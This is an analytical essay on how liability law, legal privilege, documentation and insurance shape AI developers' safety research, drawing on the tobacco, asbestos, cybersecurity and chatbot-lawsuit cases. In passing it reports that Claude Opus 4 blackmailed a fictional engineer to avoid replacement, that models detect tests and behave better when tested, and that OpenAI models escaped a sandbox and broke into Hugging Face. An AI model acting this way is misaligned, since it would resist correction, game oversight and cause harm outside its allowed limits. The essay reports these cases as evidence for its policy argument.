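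*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) describes how Brown & Williamson's lawyers tried to keep scientific information from plaintiffs. They tried to control the words scientists used about smoking and health, bring all potentially damaging internal research under legal privilege, and keep the company from learning about damaging results at other BAT companies.

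Another step was to remove what the lawyers called "deadwood." In a 1985 memo, the company lawyer J. Kendrick Wells recommended labeling much of the biological research deadwood and shipping it to England. He also advised that nobody make notes or lists while doing so.

Other cigarette companies did similar things. For *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard searched internal documents and court records and found that lawyers had vetted in-house research and told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results. At a Minnesota trial, the state's lawyer produced a document suggesting that authors could rewrite "objectionable" sections of their reports. According to Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*, a tobacco scientist testified that lawyers could properly advise on wording, especially if a report was ambiguous.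 The same article reports that a defense lawyer complained that the state was taking documents out of context.

The tobacco industry also paid for research outside its own laboratories. In 1954 it set up the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), which it presented to the public as independent. A board of scientists reviewed CTR's ordinary grants, but lawyers chose its "special projects." The Department of Justice (2003), which sued the industry, described in its proposed findings how each major company approved the lawyers' recommendations. Many of the projects looked for causes of smokers' diseases other than smoking, and some helped the companies find scientists who would testify for them.

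*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how lawyers selected the industry's external research and how the industry used it to influence public policy. Scientific merit played little part in the selection. At a 1981 meeting, an industry lawyer explained that if the scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research disliked a proposed project, the lawyers could fund it through a separate account. Of one such project he said, "We wanted to protect it under the lawyers."

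These projects clearly fail the checks above. No plausible result would have led the companies to withdraw a cigarette, and the lawyers could keep unfavorable results private. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces the passage in which a federal judge found in 2006 that cigarette companies had suppressed, concealed and terminated research over roughly fifty years, partly to protect themselves in litigation.

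For about four decades the companies paid no damages to the smokers who sued them. Their control over research was one reason, but many jurors also blamed smokers for smoking, and few plaintiffs could afford to fight companies that contested everything. The Center for Public Integrity (2013), a nonprofit news organization, reports that a Minnesota judge eventually ordered the companies to release some 40,000 documents they had claimed were privileged. Shortly afterward, in 1998, the companies settled the case for $6.6 billion.

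### Georgia-Pacific's asbestos studies

In 2005 the building products company Georgia-Pacific faced nearly $1 billion in liability for joint compound, a putty that seals the gaps between wall panels. Its compound had once contained asbestos, and people who had sanded it decades earlier were developing cancer. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the company paid 18 scientists $6 million for studies it hoped would clear the product. The studies would pay for themselves if they reduced the liability by about 0.6%.

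The studies could hardly have changed a decision about the product, because Georgia-Pacific had stopped using asbestos in it by 1977. Fred Boelter, one of the consultants, said his firm's work filled a gap in what scientists knew about workers' past exposure. That may be true, but the gap had existed for thirty years before the company funded research to fill it.

The company's chief litigation lawyer arranged for Stewart Holm, its head of toxicology, to work on the project under the legal department. Holm, who had never worked on asbestos, was to mark all his notes and reports as privileged. He hired the toxicologist David Bernstein to oversee experiments on rats.

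In a pilot study, rats breathed asbestos for six hours a day over five days. The preferred way to test whether a fiber causes cancer is a two-year inhalation study, and Bernstein had sat on the expert panel that endorsed that method. Holm testified that Bernstein had considered the five-day test good enough to predict disease. On his lawyer's advice, Holm declined to say why nobody had done a two-year study.

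The short test mainly measures how quickly the lungs clear the fibers, and critics replied that fibers can start a cancer before they disappear. In earlier research on other materials, Bernstein and his colleagues had chosen the same type of asbestos because they needed a substance that would reliably harm rats, and it gave the rats lung tumors. The new program could help the defense without falsified data, largely because of the choice of test.

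The program produced thirteen journal articles. Georgia-Pacific said it had disclosed its role and that independent scientists had reviewed the papers. But Andrias (2013), writing for a unanimous New York appeals court in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, noted that two articles falsely denied that the company had helped design the study, analyze the data or prepare the manuscript. None of the articles disclosed that Georgia-Pacific's lawyers had reviewed the drafts.

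Privilege doesn't protect communications that further a fraud. The court found enough reason to suspect fraud that it ordered Georgia-Pacific to show its internal communications to a judge in private, though it didn't find that the company had committed fraud. It also ordered the company to give plaintiffs the raw data behind the published studies. Georgia-Pacific planned to use those studies at trial, and the court held that it couldn't do so while hiding data that might undermine them.

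This ruling makes it harder to publish a misleading study but does less about studies that are never published. Andrias limited the order on raw data to studies the company had published or would publish. According to an earlier New York court ruling, the court-appointed official who first heard the dispute had doubted that privilege covers anything intended for publication. Even if the official was right, a company could commission ten studies through its lawyers, publish the three that helped, and have a decent chance of keeping the other seven private.

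### Breach investigations without written reports

Lawyers now often direct the investigation into how hackers broke into a company's computers, because privilege is more likely to cover a security firm's findings if the firm is helping a lawyer give legal advice. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about this practice between 2020 and 2022.

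None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after a court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach. One said the share of his cases that produced a written report had fallen from about three-quarters to about a quarter.

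When lawyers allow a report, they edit it closely. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." Some lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations, because if investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, the next plaintiffs can fault it for not making the other six. Lawyers were also more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good, so companies with poor security, which have the most to learn, are less likely to get a written account of what went wrong.

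Most of the investigators thought that leaving advice unwritten did lasting damage. A company can't check its progress against that advice a year later, and its technical staff lose a document they could have used to ask for a bigger budget. Many lawyers replied that spoken advice is enough. Some also said that written recommendations are often boilerplate meant to sell more services. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterward.

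Legal concerns interfered less with security work done before a breach. Courts rarely treat routine security audits as privileged, even when a lawyer supervises them. After a 2015 breach, for example, the health insurer Premera had to hand over earlier audits because they were a normal part of its business. Some lawyers admitted toning down such audits, but most of the people interviewed thought companies still had good reason to do them, since preventing a breach is worth much more than avoiding a document that could hurt them in court.

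If courts treat AI developers the same way, a developer will struggle to keep its routine evaluations private by sending them through a lawyer. It will have a better chance of keeping an investigation private if the investigation begins after a user's death, when a lawsuit is likely. Privilege may therefore most harm the study of incidents, from which developers could learn the most about how their models hurt people. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* argues that Congress should create a separate privilege for breach investigations, so that companies don't have to organize them around their lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues would combine such a privilege with a duty to disclose the underlying technical evidence.

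### When paperwork changes behavior

Records can be mostly for show even if nobody hides anything. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992) that American employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating offices and written policies that looked like compliance, whether or not they led to fairer treatment of workers. She and her colleagues later studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took such structures as a sign that an employer had obeyed the law, especially when they couldn't directly observe what was in dispute, just as they can't directly observe whether an AI model is safe.

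Ari Waldman similarly found in "Privacy Law's False Promise" (2020) that companies often have compliance staff and software vendors implement privacy law through policies, impact assessments and audit trails. In 2017, for instance, an outside auditor told the US government that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

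But routine paperwork sometimes changes what people do. A 2009 study tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Staff had to stop and confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, however, a 2014 study found no significant drop in either. The hospitals reported using them almost every time, so one possible explanation is that many surgical teams ticked the boxes without properly doing the checks.

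In "Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces. They found that diversity training and evaluations of managers did less to bring women and Black employees into management than giving a particular person or committee responsibility for the results, and that their effect was small. For AI developers, this suggests that a safety form is more likely to help if the person who must complete it before a launch has the authority to stop the launch.

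### System cards, benchmark scores and safety cases

System cards make a developer's test results public, but the developer chooses which results to include. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent AI agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. Results can also come too late for outsiders to use them to object before a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, a few weeks later.

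Some system cards contain results that a defense lawyer would surely have preferred to leave out. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of a test where it was about to be replaced. Publishing this result is good evidence that the test could come out badly and that the company was willing to say so. It is weaker evidence that the test affected the release, since Anthropic released the model anyway. A card would be more informative if it listed what the developer changed because of each bad result.

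Benchmark scores are easy to show a jury, but they are also easy to select favorably. "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking before releasing Llama 4. That ranking measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but a developer could select safety scores the same way. "Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more generally capable. A developer could therefore report steady progress on safety without doing any safety research.

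A larger problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), researchers showed several models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, its pass rate on the better of the two tests described earlier might rise from 30% to 95%, making that test as useless as the other.

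Safety training can make test results harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning caused some of the improvement. A company that published only the two percentages would have impressive evidence to show a jury. OpenAI and Apollo also published the findings about the model's reasoning, as one would expect if they wanted to know whether the training worked.

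Safety cases can fail badly, even though they should be harder to fake because they have to connect the evidence to a conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. They left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and missed the danger that probably destroyed the plane. The safety case could have prevented the accident if they had treated it as a search for hazards.

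Developers can invite outsiders to challenge their safety arguments. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but criticized parts of the reasoning. A specific argument is also easier for plaintiffs to use against the developer. If a safety case relies on a monitoring system to catch dangerous behavior and the system fails, everyone can see which claim was wrong. A lawyer might therefore prefer a vaguer document, though an engineer would find it less useful because it would be harder to tell which claim had failed.

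### The case for structured documentation

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough records can make AI development safer and lower a careful company's legal costs. They want developers to write a safety case for each major release, record unexpected abilities that appear during training, and explain how they weighed the risks. An independent safety board with the power to halt development would help ensure that somebody acts on the records.

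Kierans and colleagues argue in part that voluntary standards already matter in court. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests in a risk framework that developers have a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risks. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. But Kierans and colleagues go too far when they suggest that lacking such a plan is itself a breach of the duty of care, since a jury can consider a voluntary standard but doesn't have to follow it.

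Aviation and nuclear power offer useful comparisons. Aviation software developers have to document how they meet each safety requirement, and outsiders check the work. Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster but overlooked awkward facts. These comparisons don't measure how much safety the records themselves produced, because aviation also has inspectors who can ground a plane.

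In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect greater liability to lead companies to involve lawyers early and adopt symbolic safeguards that reduce legal exposure without making AI much safer. They base this partly on the record of cyber insurance. They prefer laws that require companies to report their risks and incidents.

The disagreement is partly about which records a company would choose to keep. A developer with good results gains by documenting them, as Kierans and colleagues say. But recording how executives weighed a known danger against profits is much riskier, as Viscusi's experiment with mock jurors suggests. Developers will probably volunteer the reassuring parts of a safety record and leave out the rest. A mandatory template would help only if it required failed tests, rejected fixes and the reasons for each release,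 and if someone outside the company checked the answers.

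## Insolvency, insurance and research that benefits everyone

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. A developer with $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, whether its system does $6 billion of damage or $200 billion, so the damage beyond $5 billion does not deter it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) pointed out that such a company has too little reason to reduce the risk or to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

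### A catastrophe larger than the company

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programs. If it does nothing, the chance of the harm is 2%. The table shows the costs under strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost | Total cost counting all harm |
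|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

The company buys the basic program, though society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Upgrading would cost $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only $45 million.

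The company would make a better choice even with far less than $200 billion to lose. It would buy the advanced program if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive program if it had more than $37.5 billion.

Limited assets can also make safety slightly cheaper for a company, as the economist Randolph Beard noted in 1990, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. But with a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, the expected saving on a $200 million program is only $200,000.

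### Whether a fault rule does better

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives a company near insolvency a better incentive than strict liability does, because the company can escape liability altogether by being careful. Suppose a court would always find the developer at fault if it bought the basic program and never if it bought the advanced one. The advanced program would then cost the developer $50 million in total and the basic one $60 million, so the developer would upgrade. If the court still found the developer at fault 40% of the time after it upgraded, upgrading would save it no money.

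No fault-based rule would persuade this developer to buy the comprehensive program, since it can always buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million. A court that applied Learned Hand's test perfectly would require the comprehensive program, but the developer still wouldn't buy it.

Negligence does better than strict liability in another of Ramakrishnan's examples. A developer can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. If the developer has $500 billion, it loses everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, if a jury would excuse the developer after the safer release, choosing that release saves it an expected $5 billion.

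The drawback of negligence is that it rewards whatever persuades a jury. Suppose the developer with $5 billion buys the basic program and a $1 million records package, and the records lower its chance of being found at fault from 100% to 50%. Its total cost is then $36 million, which is less than the cost of the advanced program even if courts always excuse a company that buys it. When a company can lose only a small part of the harm, good records can easily be a better investment than measures that make its AI safer.

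Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's top lawyer could use the threat of bankruptcy to argue for better testing and safeguards. That could well lead to more evaluations, but it could also make records less candid, as has happened when lawyers direct investigations of data breaches.

### How much the largest developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. To pay, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed investors willing to put in more money after a disaster.

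Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have equaled ten years of revenue at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the same judgment would now equal less than four months of revenue. But the company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. It would probably still need outside money to pay, and if it went bankrupt, victims would compete with its other creditors.

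Elon Musk's xAI has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to the *International Business Times UK*. Trout had already considered xAI better able to pay than most start-ups.

Trout concludes that insolvency is a smaller problem than competition and spillovers, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This doubt is only an intuition, but Trout also has a good argument. The standard model counts only a company's current assets, while the owners of a bankrupt developer would also lose its future profits. In early 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. With that much to lose, the company in the table would buy the comprehensive program.

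The $20 billion test is too easy, though, because a catastrophe could be far larger. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. Suppose an AI system could cause a loss that large, and another $800 million of safety work would lower the chance of it from 0.1% to 0.05%. The work would prevent $8 billion of expected harm but reduce a $60 billion company's expected losses by only $30 million. So the largest developers may have enough at stake to take a $200 billion risk seriously, but they are still judgment-proof for the worst outcomes.

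### Research that rivals can use

Competition encourages some kinds of safety research more than others. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer that fixes this problem wins business, but they can't tell whether one model is slightly less likely to cause a rare catastrophe. Trout argues that developers racing for market share therefore neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman AI. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority, though the survey didn't measure what companies spend.

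Spillovers discourage safety research even at a company with plenty of money. Suppose the illustrative developer has four rivals with identical systems. A foundational interpretability project would cost $30 million and lower the yearly chance of a $400 million accident from 10% to 6% at all five companies, but new kinds of models would make the method useless after a year. The project would prevent $80 million of expected harm, but each company would save only $16 million, so none would fund it alone, even under strict liability.

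Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability can't solve this problem by itself, and suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Secrecy doesn't solve it either, because rivals usually find out about a new idea soon after a developer starts using it.

Trout distinguishes incremental from exploratory safety research. Much incremental research refines established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies do a lot of this because it soon improves their products. Exploratory research might look for an entirely new way of building AI that would let engineers prove mathematically that it is safe. Such research is expensive, it may fail, and competitors can copy it if it succeeds. Experts disagree about how much exploratory research will be needed to make AI safe.

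Companies fund some exploratory work. Anthropic has published interpretability research that its rivals can use, so it must have reasons other than reducing its legal bills. But liability adds the least incentive to fund research that is both foundational and aimed at rare catastrophes, because competitors get much of the benefit and the company funding the research would never have had to pay for most of the harm it prevents.

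### Insurance as a way to pay for research

An insurer that covered all five developers in the example would pay for accidents at each of them. Funding the $30 million project would save it $80 million, so it would have a reason to fund the research even though none of its customers would.

Insurance can also make a judgment-proof company pay for risks it would otherwise ignore. The company pays a yearly premium, which is lower for safer companies if the insurer can tell how safe they are. Suppose the law required the developer with $5 billion to carry $20 billion of insurance, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The developer's total cost would be $260 million with the basic program, $175 million with the advanced program and $225 million with the comprehensive one, so it would buy the advanced program. If the law required $40 billion of insurance, the developer would buy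 the comprehensive program.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Trout therefore proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of coverage for specific catastrophes, including ones that insurers normally exclude. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

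In the example, premiums alone wouldn't change the developer's choice if it had $2 billion of insurance, because the basic program would cost $80 million in total and the advanced program $85 million. The insurer would have to refuse coverage unless the developer bought the advanced program.

Insurers might not offer even this much. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to cover losses of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, but expects little coverage to be available much beyond $500 million. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

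American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer. The mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to join an industry institute that inspects their plants, and the results affect their premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint underwriter, has its own engineers and inspectors. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout attributes much of this decline to insurers. But regulators also inspect the plants and can revoke their licenses. Insurance also didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, whose operator already had liability coverage. The industry created the mutual and the institute only after the accident.

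Studies of pollution provide better evidence. One that Trout cites, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when a state replaced its public cleanup fund with private insurance. But for small, frequent pollution incidents, the studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance sometimes creates moral hazard, meaning that companies take less care because someone else will pay for the losses.

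Trout thinks an AI insurer would support evaluations of dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents and "possibly" interpretability. Car insurers similarly funded crash-test ratings. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. Much exploratory research would still need another source of money.

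The liability rule also affects what research an insurer would fund. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might avoid funding research that raised the standard of care, because its customers would then lose more lawsuits. This is one reason Trout thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability.

Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, and so has an interest in the outcome. Trout completed the research before joining the company.

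### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can judge AI safety well enough to improve it, because insurers have had more than two decades to do this for cybersecurity and have mostly failed. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers didn't know how common or expensive they were. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

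Insurers usually assessed a customer with a long questionnaire, which often missed important details such as how the customer had set up its encryption. Customers and brokers wanted easy checks, and a strict insurer risked losing business to a lenient one. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little or no discount.

If AI insurance worked this way, the developer in the example would pay the same premium whichever program it bought. Its only financial reason to prevent a catastrophe would be the $5 billion of its own that it could lose, so it would go back to the basic program.

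Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to assess, partly because experts don't agree on which safeguards work best.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can also test an AI model directly, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Even crude premiums would discourage developers from deploying risky systems too widely, since those that deployed more would pay more.

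Basing premiums on size is reasonable, but it does little to encourage safety research. Such a premium falls when a company sells less, but not when it learns how to make its models safer. To reward safety research, an insurer would need evaluations that can distinguish a safer developer from a more dangerous one.

A single compulsory insurer would not lose customers to a more lenient competitor. But if the developers owned it, they could vote for easier checks. Trout expects peer pressure to prevent this, since an accident at one company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear companies seem to have learned this from Three Mile Island, but AI companies haven't yet had an accident of that kind.

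### Insurers exclude AI

For now, many insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they are adding exclusions to ordinary business policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

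Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. But insurers have good reason to be nervous, because they normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once.

The developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, which is 0.15% of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. Specialist AI insurers mostly serve other businesses and cover at most $25–50 million per customer.

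CSIS worries mainly that businesses without insurance will stop adopting AI. A lack of insurance could either increase or reduce safety research. An uninsured developer that can afford its losses has more reason to prevent them, because nobody else will pay. If its business customers' own policies no longer cover AI, they may also want better evidence that its models are safe, which would encourage evaluations. But the developer has no insurer to inspect its models or pay for research shared with rivals.

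Exclusions could also leave more small companies judgment-proof. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a small app maker might have to bear most of the cost of an accident. If it couldn't pay, victims would have more reason to sue OpenAI, much as patients sued DuPont after the maker of their jaw implants went bankrupt.

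### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes another way to deal with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or insure against. When an AI system causes a smaller harm associated with such a risk, a court could add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money.

An incident in July 2026 shows what a near miss might look like. OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be fairly small. But the incident suggests that a more capable model could escape and do much more harm.

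Suppose a catastrophe would do H dollars of harm and has a chance c of happening each year, while a near miss has a chance n. To make the developer pay for the expected harm of the catastrophe, a court should charge it this much for each near miss:

D = (c/n)H

If a $200 billion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening and a near miss has a 5% chance, the right amount of damages for a near miss is $4 billion. A company with $5 billion could only just pay this. If near misses were only ten times as common as catastrophes, the amount would be $20 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that the approach fails for catastrophes unlikely to come with any warning.

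American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a $4 billion punitive award would be 400 times the compensation.

A court would also need technical research that mostly doesn't exist. Researchers would have to show that the near miss and the catastrophe could have the same cause, and estimate how often such a near miss would lead to a catastrophe. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, they could repeat the test in a secure environment, give the models more time or better tools, and measure how much further they got. They might also be able to use interpretability to tell whether the models had made an isolated mistake or had a general tendency to get around restrictions. A shared record of incidents would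 help them estimate how common near misses are.

Developers would have mixed reasons to fund this work. Evidence that an incident was harmless could save a company billions of dollars, but an investigation could also link the incident to a catastrophic risk, so the company might prefer not to look closely. A company could also train its models to avoid small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely. That would lower n but leave c unchanged, so the company would pay less for the same danger unless the court noticed and raised D. Someone else would therefore have to do some of the research. An insurer is a plausible candidate because it would need similar estimates to set premiums.

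## What AI developers funded after they were sued

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, in the first major lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. The company announced new safety features the same day. Developers have announced much more safety work since then, often soon after a lawsuit. But a company that needs good news may announce a safety measure it was already planning, so the dates alone don't show which work the lawsuits caused. It helps to know what developers were researching before they were sued.

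### What developers had been publishing

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted these into eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and evaluation, and on alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend. They published little on how products affect people after release.

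A separate keyword search found that only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers. The companies were credited with about six papers on flattery, persuasion and similar behavior, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots, two subjects central to the lawsuits.

The count of zero is probably slightly too low. The search terms included "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "companion" or "emotional reliance." In March 2025, the last month of the count, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on emotional reliance. One followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks.

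In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022, and also considered the companies' reasons to fund each kind of work. They were concerned about three areas that the companies had neglected: safety by design, which looks for new kinds of AI that are safe from the start; the risks that arise when AI systems interact; and "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem.

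The most recent figures, from *Whose Safety?* (2026), cover the whole field, not just developers. Work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of interpretability papers may still have grown. If the field had published 100 papers in 2020 and 1,000 in 2025, for example, interpretability papers would have increased from 56 to about 330.

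The number of papers is a poor measure of spending because one paper may take a researcher a few weeks while another may use millions of dollars of computing power. Monitoring and incident investigations rarely lead to papers. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, so their count probably understates developers' evaluation work.

Companies also choose what to publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. They add that detailed logs of how people use a product can expose its maker to lawsuits. A company that is sued could therefore do more research but publish less of it.

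Figures on computing power would better show what developers fund, but developers rarely disclose them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI. State attorneys general now cite an unkept pledge on safety computing as evidence that the company deceived the public, which gives other developers a reason not to publish a figure.

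### The chatbot lawsuits

The table lists the main lawsuits and official actions alongside what the companies announced at about the same time.

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | What the developer announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | Character.AI: pop-ups with a suicide hotline, reminders after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Parents in Texas sue Character.AI over two other children | Character.AI: a separate model for teenagers, with parental controls to follow |
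| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI: plans for parental controls and possibly a network of licensed professionals |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about companion chatbots | OpenAI: parental controls go live |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI: an expert council and new standard tests; Character.AI: a ban on open-ended chats for minors and a nonprofit safety lab |
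| November–December 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue OpenAI, which also answers the Raine suit | OpenAI: up to $2 million in research grants |

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, released new safety features only days after the second lawsuit, which was filed in Texas, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The features included a separate model for teenagers, which would take more than a few days to build, so the work must have started before that lawsuit, though it may have been a response to Garcia's. The Texas suit probably affected when the company announced the features more than whether it built them.

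In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The ruling made the legal threat to every chatbot company much more serious.

Character.AI took its biggest step in October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended conversations for people under 18 by November 25. This resembles DuPont's decision to stop selling to implant makers. The ban may well have protected teenagers, but it left the company with less reason to study how a chatbot could talk to them safely. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers for the families worried about the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on the chatbots.

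In the same announcement, Character.AI said it would set up an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to develop safety methods for AI entertainment and share them with other organizations. Competitors could use the results, so liability alone gave the company little reason to fund the lab.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury in those cases will decide how much testing a careful chatbot company should have done.

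### OpenAI's new tests

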